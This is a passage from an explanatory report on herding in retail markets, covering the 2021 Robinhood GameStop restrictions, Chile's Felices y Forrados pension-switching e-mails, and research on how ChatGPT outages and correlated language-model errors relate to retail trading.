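Robinhood kept the block in place all day. The block couldn't reduce that morning's bill, which was for trades already made, but it probably helped cut the next day's requirement to $354 million. On 29 January customers could buy again, but only up to a total holding of one share in most of the 50 restricted stocks and five in the rest. By 2 February Robinhood had raised about $3 billion in new funding, more than it needed to trade normally according to its own models, but limits on GameStop and AMC lasted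 until the evening of 4 February.

Bodson testified that the NSCC did not tell any broker to restrict trading. The committee staff found that brokers had responded very differently:

| Broker | Buying blocked on 28 January | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Robinhood | 13 stocks, all day | Could not afford the margin |
| Interactive Brokers | 22 stocks, about 8 a.m. to 10 p.m. | Said it was protecting itself and its customers from volatility |
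| Apex Clearing | 3 stocks, about three hours | Feared a margin demand of about $1 billion |
| E*TRADE | GameStop and AMC, last hour of trading | Technical outage |
| Charles Schwab and TD Ameritrade | None | Had ample capital |

Apex clears trades for hundreds of smaller brokers, including Webull and SoFi. At 10 a.m. it saw an estimate that its requirement could jump from about $68 million to $1 billion, and it told all of them to stop customers buying GameStop, AMC and the headphone maker Koss. Only one refused. More than half of the $1 billion was an extra capital charge that Apex had calculated itself, and the committee staff traced it to a single trade that someone had to verify by hand. One company's mistaken estimate led hundreds of brokers to block the same purchases within hours.

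Market makers were also struggling. Wolverine, a small one with two people in its share-trading business, told Robinhood that it was "on the cusp of disaster" and asked it to send its orders elsewhere. Robinhood threatened to take away Wolverine's options business too, and Wolverine's managing partner overruled his staff and kept accepting the orders.

### Was the brake fair?

Customers complained that Robinhood had blocked buying but still allowed selling. This would tend to push the price down, whereas an ordinary trading halt stops everyone from doing either. The committee staff found that the value of GameStop shares held by Robinhood customers fell from a peak of $2.6 billion before the block to $1.2 billion the next day. That drop includes shares that customers chose to sell, so it doesn't measure their losses.

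It's also unclear how much of the fall in price the block caused. GameStop closed at $325 on 29 January, not far below its close two days earlier, even though Robinhood's customers could still buy only a handful of shares. The price collapsed over the following days, as brokers were easing their limits, and the bubble might well have burst then even without the block.

The argument for the brake is that the harm could have been worse without it. If Robinhood had missed its 10 a.m. deadline, the NSCC could have stopped clearing its trades and sold off its unfinished positions, as it did with Lehman Brothers in 2008. Robinhood's customers might then have been unable to trade anything. If the deposit had fallen short, other brokers might have had to share the loss, and several of them were also under pressure that morning.

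The clearing house's need to collect margin doesn't excuse Robinhood for having too little money to pay it. Schwab had a margin requirement of about $1.1 billion that day and spare capital of about $3.1 billion, and its customers kept buying GameStop. Whether a customer could buy depended on her choice of broker, not on anything she had done. She had no practical way to check beforehand whether her broker had enough money to cover the margin on its customers' trades.

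The waiver has critics too. The extra charge exists to discourage brokers from taking on more risk than their capital can support, and the NSCC waived it when that risk was greatest. Bodson defended the decision, saying that extraordinary volatility had inflated the charges. *Games of hazard*, a commentary on the website Risk.net, said the NSCC had an extraordinary amount of freedom for an organisation that is supposed to run on rules. The committee staff found that the NSCC had been more likely to waive the charge on days when the total was higher, which gives brokers reason to expect that they may not have to pay in a crisis. Before the NSCC granted the waiver that morning, one Robinhood executive had assured colleagues that the company was too big for the NSCC to shut down.

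### Who was held to account

Investors filed more than 50 lawsuits over the restrictions, according to Cravath, the law firm that defended Robinhood. A federal court in Florida took over the cases in April 2021 and sorted them into four groups.

One group accused Robinhood of breaching its duties to its customers under state law. The court dismissed those claims in January 2022. An appeals court upheld the dismissal in August 2023, ruling that the customer contract gave Robinhood "the right to do exactly what it did" (Keely, *11th Circ. Affirms Dismissal Of Robinhood 'Meme Stock' Case*, 2023). In October 2024 the same appeals court upheld the dismissal of a suit against Apex (Law360, *11th Circuit Affirms Dismissal Of Short Squeeze Investor Suit Under N.Y. Law*, 2024).

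Another group alleged that Robinhood had conspired with Citadel Securities, the market maker that handled many of its orders. The two companies had a tense call on the night of 27 January, but the committee staff found that it was about the fees Citadel paid for those orders. The Florida court dismissed the conspiracy case, and the appeal court upheld the dismissal in June 2024. The appeal court held that a fall in the price of the investors' own shares did not show harm to competition in the markets they had described, according to *Game Stopped* (Inside Class Actions, 2024). Cravath reports that the court refused to let investors sue as a class in the remaining securities claims against Robinhood.

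Regulators were not much tougher. In June 2021 the brokerage industry's own regulator, FINRA, imposed its largest penalty to date on Robinhood, but for its outages in March 2020 and failures of supervision, not for the GameStop restrictions. The SEC staff report made no new policy recommendations. The most direct reform came in May 2024, when the time to complete most US share trades fell from two business days to one, which reduces the margin brokers must post. The committee staff had warned that faster completion would not be enough by itself, since the surge happened after an earlier cut from three days to two.

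No one was held legally responsible for the surge itself. The courts considered whether Robinhood had broken a contract or joined a conspiracy, and neither question covers someone who bought at $400 because 900,000 other accounts were trading the same stock. Deliberately causing a short squeeze is illegal in the United States, but Allen and colleagues consider it unclear whether the law covers forum users who encourage one another to buy. Those users' posts could at least show what they intended. If thousands of AI agents bought the same stock because they shared a model, there might be no agreement or intention to find. A customer whose broker blocked her agent halfway through such a surge would probably have signed a contract allowing the broker to do so.

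## Chilean pension savers who followed one adviser

Many pension savers in Chile followed the advice of one firm, Felices y Forrados ("Happy and Loaded"), whereas GameStop's buyers drew on thousands of forum posts. From 2011, the firm e-mailed its subscribers whenever it thought they should change funds. They all got the same instruction on the same evening, which makes this the closest precedent from before AI for many non-experts relying on one source.

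Da, Larrain and colleagues (2018) concluded in *Destabilizing Financial Advice* that the firm's advice caused flows of money large enough to move share prices and make them more volatile. The figures for individual tests come from their April 2016 working paper, *Coordinated Noise Trading*, and mostly concern the first 15 recommendations. Aldunate, Da and colleagues (2023) studied all 82 recommendations that the firm made between July 2011 and February 2020 in *Pension Fund Flows, Exchange Rates, and Covered Interest Rate Parity*.

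### Five funds and one e-mail

Chilean workers must pay 10% of their income, up to a ceiling, into a personal account with one of a handful of private pension companies. Each company offers five funds, from A, the riskiest, to E, the safest. Fund A holds mostly shares, many of them foreign, and fund E holds mostly Chilean bonds. Savers who make no choice pass through B, C and D as they get older, so anyone in A or E chose that fund.

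A saver can ask to switch funds on any day. The company carries out the switch four business days later, using the two funds' prices on the second day after the request. If requests would move more than 5% of a fund's assets in a day, the requests above that limit wait and are handled in the order they arrived.

Felices y Forrados at first charged about $20 a year. In its early e-mails, it told subscribers to move from fund A to fund E or back, with little explanation, and it never disclosed its method. Da and colleagues found that it tended to recommend fund A after a good week for Chilean shares, though past returns explained little of its timing. By 2020 it had 130,000 paying subscribers and 690,000 Facebook followers.

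### How the money moved

Once the firm became well known in 2012, its recommendations often moved $1 billion to $4 billion between funds in a month. The pension companies had to trade roughly 10% of fund A's shares and 20% of fund E's bonds within days.

Savers might have been reacting to the same market news as the firm, but differences between pension companies suggest that the e-mails mattered. The firm advertised mainly on social media, and customers of one pension company, Modelo, were 24 years old on average, compared with 38 for the whole system. In months when the firm recommended fund A, Modelo's A fund took in money equal to about 12% of its assets, compared with about 4% for other companies' A funds. Young people may also react faster to news, so this isn't conclusive.

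Aldunate and colleagues had records of individual transfers from 2014 to 2020. About 45% of the transfers (3.6 million, made by some 384,000 people) matched a recommendation from the previous two weeks or so. Some of these matches must be coincidences, because from 2018 the firm issued new advice about every two weeks. But among people who switched 74 times, nearly 80% of transfers matched, which is hard to explain by chance.

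Most people who tried the advice seem to have stopped following it. *Effects of fund switches for Chilean pension members and their macroeconomic/financial impact* (Mosher and Antolin, 2020) cites research in which fewer than 0.5% of switchers followed the firm in at least half of their trades. That research covered 2007 to 2016, so it missed the firm's busiest years. The two results are compatible if a small group kept following the e-mails while many others followed them only briefly.

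Subscribers were responding to a common source, but some other savers were probably copying them. Requests stayed high for several days after each e-mail, and Da and colleagues suggest that subscribers were passing the advice on to people who hadn't paid for it.

### What happened to prices

The firm sent its e-mails after the market closed. On the next trading day, Chilean shares moved about 1.1% in the recommended direction, relative to shares worldwide. They stayed near that level for over a week and returned to where they started within 15 trading days. Citing a later version of the paper, the OECD's *Switching investments in defined contribution retirement savings arrangements* reports that the effect disappeared within ten days.

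A fairly small amount of trading produced this move. An average recommendation shifted about $2 billion, of which roughly 17%, or $340 million, went into or out of Chilean shares. That was only 0.5% of the $70 billion in shares available to trade, but more than a day and a half of normal trading volume.

Fifteen events make a small sample, and the conditions that prompted the e-mails could also have moved prices. Da and colleagues therefore modelled the firm's behaviour and identified 17 dates between 2003 and 2006, before the firm existed, when it would probably have issued a recommendation. Share prices showed no clear move after those dates. The effect was also larger for the last eight e-mails, which had more followers, than for the first seven (1.0% against a statistically insignificant 0.45%).

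Government bond prices barely moved. Fund E held about 16% of its assets in cash, compared with 3% for fund A, so it could pay departing savers without selling many bonds.

The peso moved too, because about three quarters of fund A was in foreign assets. Aldunate and colleagues estimate that a full switch between A and E required the pension companies to trade almost $850 million worth of pesos, and that this moved the exchange rate by 0.59% over a few days. The firm's advice was about shares and bonds, and its subscribers probably didn't know they were moving the currency.

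### Who gained

A trader who read the e-mail in the evening could buy Chilean shares the next morning, then sell them at a higher price to the pension companies, which had to buy the same shares over the following days. Her profit would depend entirely on the savers who acted after her. Da and colleagues think such trading helps explain why prices jumped on the first day, while the extra trading volume built up over two weeks. Pinto-Avalos, Bowe and Hyde found evidence in *Financial advisory firms, asset reallocation and price pressure in the FOREX market* that some institutions may also trade ahead of the pension funds in the currency market.

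Subscribers couldn't profit in the same way. Even one who sent her request within minutes got the second day's price, after most of the jump. If she was moving into fund A, she overpaid by about 1.1% on the Chilean shares that made up 17% of it, or roughly 0.2% of her money. A temporarily weaker peso could add another 0.3% to her loss. The loss on each switch was small, but the firm recommended 82 switches.

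The firm advertised a much better record. Someone who had followed every e-mail from July 2011 to March 2014 would have gained 26.5%, compared with 21.0% in fund E and 15.8% in fund A. But the lead came from the first few e-mails, when hardly anyone was following the firm, and above all from the first, in which the firm advised people to leave shares just before a large fall. Someone who started with the fifth e-mail, in March 2012, when the firm was beginning to attract attention, would have done worse than in either fund.

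Aldunate and colleagues found that following the advice returned less than fund A in six of the eight years after 2012, though most of the yearly differences were small enough to be due to chance. This is evidence that the firm had no reliable skill, but it doesn't show that its advice was ruinous. Aldunate sits on the board of a pension company, and the firm was in open dispute with such companies, but anyone can check the result using the published fund prices and the dates of the e-mails.

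The regulator's figures for everyone who has switched funds since 2014, whether or not they followed the firm, depend heavily on the benchmark. Mosher and Antolin report that 72.6% of switchers did worse than they would have in the default funds, but only 25.3% did worse than they would have in their original fund.

### How the funds protected themselves

From mid-2012 the pension companies held more cash in funds A and E. In fund A they also replaced some Chilean shares with exchange-traded funds, which are easier to sell. Modelo, whose customers switched most, increased fund A's cash about twice as fast as the other companies. Cash holdings fell in funds B, C and D, which the adviser seldom recommended, so a general move into cash doesn't explain the increase in A and E.

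Holding cash helps a fund meet sudden withdrawals, but cash usually earns less than shares or bonds over a working life. Everyone in funds A and E bore the cost of those lower returns, including people who had never heard of the firm. Da and colleagues estimate that ten percentage points of unnecessary cash reduce risk-adjusted returns by 0.1% a month. They assume that returns have a standard deviation of 20% a month, which is closer to normal for shares over a year, so the cost was probably nearer 0.1% a year.

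### What the authorities tried

Chile already had the four-day delay and the 5% cap when the firm's e-mails became popular. The delay existed to catch clerical errors, and the cap to prevent abrupt outflows. Both made savers wait, but prices still jumped on the first day because outside traders could act before the funds did. The cap mattered mainly at small companies such as Modelo.

The cap may even have made the herding worse. If savers want to move 20% of a fund and only 5% can leave each day, the last of them get out several days after the first. Savers who expect a queue therefore have a reason to join it early, and the more people they expect in it, the stronger that reason is. Economists call this strategic complementarity, and Da and colleagues conclude in the published paper that it increased the flows. On average, though, savers gained little by moving early, because prices had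 moved before anyone's switch went through.

In June 2013 the pension regulator published a report criticising the firm, and Google searches for its name spiked. Savers were still free to follow the firm's advice, and the switching continued. The share of savers who actively switched rose from 6.3% in 2014 to 18.7% in 2018, according to Mosher and Antolin, who think advisers of this kind may have contributed.

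Their August 2020 report, written for Chile's Financial Stability Council, compared the country's rules with those of 29 other jurisdictions. Seven of the 30 limited how often savers could switch between funds. Latvia allowed two switches a year and Slovenia one, while Chile had no such limit. Such limits restrict savers, including those with good reasons to switch. A limit of two switches a year would have prevented savers from following most of the firm's recommendations, which averaged more than nine a year, but thousands of them could still have switched on the same day.

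The consumer protection agency then sued the advisory firm for false advertising, and in July 2023 a court ruled against the firm and fined it about $40,000. At the end of 2023 the decision was under appeal, and the firm had been closed for two years.

The firm had closed because of a new law. The law spent about six years in Congress before its publication on 13 April 2021, according to Deloitte's *Ley 21-314* (2021). It required pension advisers to register and carry insurance, the trade publication FundPro reported. Aldunate and colleagues write that the firm couldn't meet the new capital requirements, which the authorities had introduced largely to drive such advisers out of the market. On 30 July the two regulators issued a joint rule for the remaining advisers, according to an announcement by the financial regulator, the CMF (2021).

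It's unclear how much the closure reduced herding. Chile allowed three emergency withdrawals between July 2020 and April 2021, and savers took out more than $50 billion, about 30% of the system's assets. Withdrawals on that scale would hide any change in ordinary switching, which is partly why Aldunate and colleagues ended their study in February 2020.

### One e-mail and one shared model

People who share an AI model consult it at different times and in different circumstances, which alone should spread their orders out more than if they all received the same instruction at once. A 28-year-old who asks her agent about her pension in March may get a different answer from a 60-year-old who asks in July, and both answers may be sensible.

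The financial crisis gives some idea of how people act when they share bad news but not an adviser. Fund A fell 20% in October 2008, and Mosher and Antolin report that 3% of its members moved to fund E. Da and colleagues found that the flows during the crisis were small compared with those that later followed the e-mails. Agents running on the same model could behave more like the subscribers if something prompts them all with the same question at once. For example, a default setting might have every agent review its owner's pension on the first of the month, or an app might send them all an alert when shares fall by 5%.

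Agents wouldn't need several days to send in their requests, as Chilean savers did. Under a first-come, first-served cap, an owner's place in the queue would therefore depend on how quickly her software ran. Chile's four-day delay would still hold back the switches, but it would also give other traders time to trade before them.

Felices y Forrados had about as many subscribers in 2020 as Robinhood has customers with agent accounts, but its subscribers could move their entire pension savings with one request, and the Chilean market was much smaller.

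Felices y Forrados was also easy to regulate because it was one company that openly sold pension advice. The 2021 rule covers help with pension decisions given by any means, according to the law firm Carey's summary of the draft, and this may include help from an AI agent. It's less clear who would have to register. It could be the company that trained the model, the company that sold the agent, or nobody if the saver had set up the agent herself.

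The firm's critics could also check its record, because they knew what it had recommended and when. An agent gives advice in many separate private conversations, so an outsider would have no similar list of recommendations to check.

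## What happens to retail trading when ChatGPT goes down

Nobody outside OpenAI has a full record of ChatGPT's answers to investors, but OpenAI publishes the times when ChatGPT stops working. An unexpected outage cuts millions of people off from the same source of advice at once, for minutes or hours. Researchers compare trading during the outage with trading at the same time of day on earlier days. If ChatGPT leads people to trade alike, their trades should become less alike while it is down.

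An outage at Robinhood stopped its customers from trading. When ChatGPT goes down, its users can still trade, so comparing trading during outages with trading at other times comes closer to isolating the effect of ChatGPT's advice.

### How separate mistakes become shared ones

*When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (Xiaoxue He, 2026) starts from an older theory about "noise traders", people who trade on something other than sound information. Independent mistakes mostly cancel out, and an investor can avoid much of the remaining risk by holding many different shares. Neither protection works if the mistakes are correlated across people and across shares.

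Suppose 1,000 small investors read that a supermarket chain's profits fell by 10%. On their own, some sell in alarm, some buy because the shares look cheap, and most do nothing. But suppose 300 of them first paste the announcement into the same chatbot, which tends to make bad news sound slightly worse than it is. All 300 then lean a little towards selling, so their mistakes don't cancel out. The chatbot also understates other supermarkets' prospects, so owning shares in several chains doesn't protect them from the error.

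Each of the 300 may well be better informed than before, but the errors they still make are now the same, so the correlation between their errors (ρ in the earlier formula) has gone up.

### Twenty-one outages

Xiaoxue He studied the 21 full ChatGPT outages in 2023 and 2024 that overlapped with US trading hours. They lasted from 16 minutes to a whole trading day, with an average of about 100 minutes, and 15 were in 2023. For each stock, the study compares every five-minute interval of an outage with the same five minutes on the previous five trading days. For example, ChatGPT failed at 12:41 p.m. on Monday 20 March 2023, so the comparison periods were the afternoons of the week before, except for Wednesday, when there was another outage.

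Trading was lighter than usual during the outages. It would have been heavier if a rush of worried investors had overloaded ChatGPT and caused them. The known causes of 11 of the outages, such as software bugs and a power failure at a data centre, were also unrelated to the stock market.

Public trading records don't show who placed an order, but American brokers often send retail orders to firms that fill them off the exchange, at prices a fraction of a cent better than the best public price. An off-exchange purchase at $19.998 instead of $20 is therefore probably a retail order. The final sample has 1.56 million five-minute observations of 2,340 stocks, all with plenty of retail trading.

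While ChatGPT was down, retail investors traded less, and the market was calmer and more liquid:

| Measure | Change during outages |
|---|---|
| Retail trading volume | −5.6% |
| Number of retail trades | −6.3% |
| Price impact (how far the price moves in the five minutes after a trade) | −15% |
| Effective spread (a measure of the cost of trading at once) | −4.4% |
| Firm-specific volatility | −12.1% |
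| Industry-level volatility | −20.6% |
| Market-level volatility | −27.5% |

Market-level volatility is the size of the swings in the market as a whole. Firm-specific volatility is the size of the swings in a company's stock that remain after subtracting the movement of its industry.

Shares also moved together less when ChatGPT was down. The main common factor is the single pattern that accounts for the most variation in shares' returns. Within industries, it explained 14.1% of the variance during outages, compared with 20.8% in the comparison periods. Across the whole market, the figures were 11.4% and 17.0%. Xiaoxue He concludes that ChatGPT acts as a "belief homogenizer" and turns scattered individual errors into a risk for the whole market.

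The proposed explanation for the change in liquidity is that retail investors normally trade slightly against the latest price move. They buy after an overnight fall and sell after a rise, which gives other traders someone to trade with. This tendency was more than five times as strong during outages, so ChatGPT may distract people from trading this way.

Xiaoxue He tested whether the shared trades were mistakes by tracking prices afterward. A price that falls after retail selling should stay down if the sellers were well informed and recover if they were overreacting. With ChatGPT available, prices fell in the 15 minutes after net retail selling and recovered over the next three to five days. This pattern was weaker when ChatGPT was down. The effect of outages was smaller for companies with many recent announcements, perhaps because their investors had more varied information to ask about.

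Prices showed no such reversal after buying. Xiaoxue He suggests that attention largely drives buying, while investors think more about information when they sell, which gives ChatGPT more influence over selling. Even so, the finding is the opposite of the Robinhood pattern, in which prices fell back after rushes of buying.

### Reasons for doubt

The market-level result rests on much less evidence than 1.56 million observations would normally provide, because market-level volatility at a given moment is the same for every stock. The 27.5% fall comes from comparing 21 outages with about 100 earlier days, so one turbulent week could change the result a lot. The comparison days for the 20 March outage came just after the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank, when share prices were swinging widely, so many afternoons would have looked calm by comparison.

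Xiaoxue He found that the fall in retail trading remained after excluding company news and outages near scheduled economic announcements, but these exclusions don't cover unscheduled events such as a bank failure. Repeating the analysis as if each outage had happened a day earlier showed no significant change in retail trading or volatility, which is somewhat reassuring. But the estimate was still 3.6% fewer retail trades, more than half the size of the real effect, so part of the drop may have begun before ChatGPT failed.

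A calmer market would also make shares move together less, whatever the cause of the calm. Variance is the square of volatility, so the falls of 27.5% and 12.1% leave market-level variance at about 53% of its usual size and firm-specific variance at about 77%. A common factor that used to explain 17.0% of the total would then explain roughly

(0.17 × 0.53) / (0.17 × 0.53 + 0.83 × 0.77) ≈ 12%

The measured figure was 11.4%. This calculation is rough, but it suggests that the fall in market volatility and the weaker common factor are largely the same finding.

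The evidence from retail orders themselves is weaker. If ChatGPT pushes people to the same side of the market, their order imbalances should shrink when it goes down. The average size of the imbalance didn't change significantly, and the estimated change was a slight increase. Imbalances did fluctuate about 1% more from one interval to the next, which Xiaoxue He takes as a sign that people were trading less alike. Some of that increase could be chance, because the balance between buyers and sellers varies more when there are fewer trades.

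Xiaoxue He also reports that retail investors disagreed more during outages, but the study infers this from turnover, the share of a company's stock that changes hands, rather than from a survey of investors. One measure subtracts the whole market's turnover from retail turnover in a stock, so it rises if other traders cut back more than retail investors do. Another measures retail trading beyond what the size of price moves would predict, so it can rise because prices moved less.

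In the main test of reversals after selling, the effects of outages were significant only at the 10% level, a weak standard. Returns over the next three days were lower after net buying during outages than after net buying at other times, and this difference was significant at the 1% level. The paper's figures therefore suggest that people made better purchases with ChatGPT than without it, although Xiaoxue He says there was no significant effect on the buying side.

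The study also has no data on prompts, answers or individual accounts, so it can't show that the people who traded less were ChatGPT users. Some users may have switched to Claude or Gemini, which would make the estimates too small. It isn't clear how many investors were using such tools. Xiaoxue He cites a 2023 survey by the broker eToro as showing that over 40% of retail investors used them, but the survey's title refers to those who "use or are open to using" them.

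### The same calm as a loss of information

Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *Does generative AI facilitate investor trading?*, found many of the same changes but drew nearly the opposite conclusion. They also found that trading volume, price impact and the variance of returns fell during ChatGPT outages. An earlier version of the paper (Cheng, Lin and Zhao, 2024) reported narrower bid–ask spreads (the gaps between the prices at which a trader can buy and sell). Cheng, Lin and Zhao interpret these changes as a loss of informed trading.

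Suppose a company publishes a 100-page report at noon, and page 70 reveals that its largest customer is leaving. Investors with ChatGPT find this in minutes and sell. The price falls quickly, which counts as volatility, and market makers widen their spreads because they fear buying from people who know more than they do. If ChatGPT is down, the price barely moves that afternoon and spreads stay narrow, so the market looks healthier even though the price takes longer to reflect the news.

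The studies by Cheng and colleagues and by Xiaoxue He do not confirm the drop independently, because they must share some outages. Chong, in *Generative AI and the stock market*, reports that Cheng and colleagues used eight outages between February and August 2023, and He lists 11 in the same months. Chong puts the fall in trading volume at about 10% of its average level, while Lee, in *Accounting for AI in the stock market*, puts it at about 6%.

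According to Chong, trading volume fell markedly only about 30 minutes into an outage. This suggests that investors were using ChatGPT to research their trades, and that those who had finished their research carried on trading. Xiaoxue He's results for retail trading held when the three shortest outages were excluded, but it would be more useful to check whether shares also started to move less alike after half an hour. If that change came in the first five minutes, the loss of ChatGPT would be an unlikely cause.

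During outages, trading fell more among institutions than among retail investors. Sheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and Asset Management*, also used outages to study hedge funds that rely on ChatGPT. An outage therefore takes a research tool away from professionals as well as a shared adviser from retail investors, and we can't tell from market-wide prices which loss made the difference. The larger fall in institutional trading would also help explain why retail turnover rose relative to the whole market's, even if retail investors didn't disagree more with each other.

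Cheng and colleagues found that trading volume fell more for companies that released news just before or during an outage, which fits their account. They also found that AI-assisted trading made share prices better reflect companies' real value over the long run. In the working paper, they used the drop in each company's trading volume during outages to estimate how much AI-assisted trading it attracted. The long-run finding is less convincing than the outage comparison itself, because companies whose trading depends heavily on ChatGPT could differ from others in many ways.

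Cheng accepts that the benefit might not last. He told Lee in an interview that the benefit came from a fairly small number of people using ChatGPT to trade. If nearly everyone relied on one tool, he said, there would "only be one voice in the market", and bad information could mislead everyone.

### What would tell the two readings apart

The shared-mistake and better-information accounts both predict less trading, lower volatility and narrower spreads during an outage, so more measurements of those won't show which account is right. The accounts differ on later prices, which should reverse after a shared mistake but not after informed trading. Xiaoxue He's results fit a shared mistake for selling and better information for buying, and Cheng and colleagues' long-run evidence also fits better information.

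Another approach is to measure how quickly prices absorb news. When they absorb it slowly, a small price rise tends to be followed by further rises, and price changes over an hour are larger than the five-minute changes alone would suggest. The working paper *Large Language Models, Price Discovery, and the Limits to Adoption* reports a shift toward this pattern during ChatGPT outages, which supports Cheng and colleagues.

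The paper also has a model in which both accounts are true. Investors who adopt AI bring more information into prices, but they also make more correlated errors. The market becomes more efficient at first, then less efficient as the shared errors begin to offset the added information. In the data, the gains peaked about 10.5 months after ChatGPT's launch, or around October 2023. All of Cheng and colleagues' outages and 14 of Xiaoxue He's 21 came before then, so the difference in dates probably doesn't explain why the two studies disagree.

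Researchers could also check whether people got similar answers. In *How Stock Market Participants Use Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Ecker, Li and colleagues (2025) studied real conversations between investors and an AI service, which the outage studies lack. Differences between users explained most of the variation in the answers, which counts against the idea that everyone hears the same thing. But different answers can still lean slightly the same way, and a slight lean across many people is enough to move a price. Ecker and colleagues also found that the average sentiment of the answers was correlated with the same day's abnormal returns. AI use was associated with both more informed trading and lower liquidity, so lower liquidity alone is not a sign of herding.

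Research on "AI sentiment", an AI-based reading of information about companies, provides direct evidence that ChatGPT moves retail investors in a common direction. WashU Olin's *ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors* (2025) reports that retail trades quickly came to follow this sentiment more closely after ChatGPT's release, and that the match weakened during outages. Short sellers had followed similar signals for years, so retail investors may have been catching up with professionals, which would look like herding.

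The best evidence would combine individual trading records with saved prompts and answers. A researcher could then see whether people who asked about the same stock received the same advice, whether they acted on it, and whether the price later reversed.

### Other outages and a ban

When one chatbot goes down, traders may switch to another, and studying outages at several companies can help with this problem. LeCompte's *Do LLM Outages Affect the Stock Market?* describes a March 2026 paper by Runjing Lu, Yongxin Xu and Luka Vulicevic that covers outages of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini from March 2023 to November 2025. The three account for nearly 80% of language-model use. Lu, Xu and Vulicevic separate severe outages at one provider from outages at several, and look at how shares react to news when an outage continues after the market closes.

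If people switch to Claude when ChatGPT fails, an outage at one provider should have little effect on how quickly prices respond to news, and an outage at several should have more. The same comparison could test for herding. Investors who switched models would stay informed but would no longer share an error specific to ChatGPT. If shares moved together less during a ChatGPT outage while prices responded to news as quickly as usual, that would be good evidence of a shared error.

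Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, found that bid–ask spreads widened during Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in 2023, whereas they narrowed during outages. The ban's length may explain the difference. A two-hour outage mostly affects that afternoon's trading, but the ban lasted several weeks, so professional analysts also had to work without ChatGPT, and their forecasts became less accurate. Xiaoxue He cites a study of individual Italian accounts by Even-Tov, Lourie and Nekrasov, which found that the ban left investors with portfolios of more closely correlated shares, so ChatGPT had apparently been helping them diversify.

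Stanco and Chung compared markets before and after ChatGPT's launch, and their results are also more favourable. According to CXO Advisory's summary, *AIs Changing Markets?*, trading volume rose, volatility fell and liquidity improved for companies with plenty of public information, with little or no change for others. But so much else changed between 2022 and 2023 that the launch may not have been the cause.

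### AI-written posts on two forums

People also read AI advice that others have requested and posted. In *Social Finance in the Age of AI*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared AI-written content from 2022 to 2024 on Seeking Alpha, a site where editors select articles about investing, and on WallStreetBets, the Reddit forum behind much of the GameStop discussion. The AI-written content helped prices reflect information on Seeking Alpha, but on WallStreetBets it stimulated discussion and amplified noise trading. Stocks with more AI-written content on WallStreetBets later had lottery-like returns, with a few large gains among many disappointments.

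This makes it hard to say whether AI advice is good or bad for markets in general. Writers on Seeking Alpha mostly used AI to process information, and an editor reviewed their articles before readers saw them. WallStreetBets users turned to AI when retail investors were already buying heavily, so their posts may have been a result of the excitement as much as a cause. Posting also adds a second way for herding to happen. Two people who privately ask ChatGPT about a stock are responding to a common source, but thousands who read one person's AI-written post can also copy that person and each other.

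### Asking a chatbot and handing over the account

All this stock market evidence is about people who consulted a chatbot or read AI-written text, mostly before ordinary investors could let an agent trade for them. People who get identical advice still act on it at different times and in different amounts. An agent that acts on the model's answer removes some of these differences, so the effect of shared errors could be larger. We can't estimate how much larger from Xiaoxue He's percentages. Laboratory studies of simulated AI traders are a more direct test.

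An investor who loses access to ChatGPT can still sell her shares, but an agent that has to query its underlying model before every order can't trade until the model comes back. Every other agent that relies on that model stops at the same time. In a falling market, this could prevent a wave of automatic selling, or it could remove buyers who would have steadied the price.

Outages affect trading programs differently when AI only helped to write them. Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, compiled a register of 5,868 AI outages and other incidents from January 2025 to October 2026 and compared it with the activity of automated traders on Ethereum, a public blockchain. On the day of an eight-hour disruption at OpenAI or Anthropic, the number of traders releasing new trading programs fell by about a third. Bots that exploit price differences between exchanges kept trading at their normal rate. These bots don't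 call a language model as they trade, because they have to act within milliseconds and a call takes several seconds.

Most of these bots' owners are not the non-experts who use a retail app, but more non-experts may start asking a model for a trading program instead of a stock tip. If the model tends to make the same mistake each time, thousands of separate programs will contain that mistake and keep running when the model goes down.

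## Do AI agents built on similar models act alike?

The ChatGPT outage studies had no data on who had asked for advice or what answers they got. Laboratory experiments avoid that problem, because the researchers choose the model, control what information each agent gets and record every decision. The experiments suggest that agents often make the same errors, even when their models come from different companies. Whether agents also copy one another seems to depend on what other information they have. All of these experiments used simulated markets, shops or games, so they can't show how agents behave with real money.

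### Similar habits in different models

Ross and colleagues gave seven language models the same 64 trading scenarios, which varied in recent price movements, volatility, analysts' views and the gap between a share's price and its true value. Any competent trader buys when the price is too low, so the researchers set aside the part of each decision explained by that gap and compared the rest.

Suppose a model usually buys one share for every dollar the price is below the true value. If the price is $20 too low, we would expect it to buy 20 shares. If it buys 26, the extra six are a response to something else, such as a recent run of price rises. Ross and colleagues calculated this difference for every model in every scenario, using the average of five answers, and then measured how closely the differences were correlated for each pair of models.

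More capable models had more closely correlated residuals. A pair's average score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, and whether one company made both models together explained 58% of the variation in correlation across the 21 pairs. Replacing test scores with users' ratings lowered this to 47.5%. Averaging the decisions of very many such models would remove only about half the variance of a single model's residuals, which implies an average correlation of just under 0.5.

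These leftovers may reflect sensible decisions rather than errors, such as buying more after favourable analyst reports. The trend could also come partly from the weakest models. MMLU-Pro scores ranged from 34.7% for a small Llama model to 88.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and a model that answers erratically will correlate poorly with any other. The 21 pairs come from only seven models, so they provide less evidence than 21 independent observations would.

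*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models were more likely to give the same wrong answer. Ross and colleagues report that the study covered more than 350 models, and that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer about 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models choosing wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time.

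In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini forecast the answers to 568 questions, and the correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82. At that level, the three models together are about as informative as 1.2 independent forecasters. The paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the typical correlation between people's errors, but that range comes from other research. Forecasters of any kind also tend to err in the same direction when something surprising happens, so the correlation depends partly on the questions. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) cites a study in which eight language models' predictions of share prices moved together.

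### How much would mixing models help?

If agents are alike because they share a model, a broker could make them less alike by spreading its customers across several models. Ross and colleagues doubt that this would address the main problem, because pairs of models from the same company were not significantly more alike than other pairs. But the paper lists eight models, two from each of four companies, and used seven in this test, so only three of the 21 pairs shared a company, which is too few to rule out a sizeable effect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* compared far more models and found that those from the same developer, or with the same base architecture, made more similar errors.

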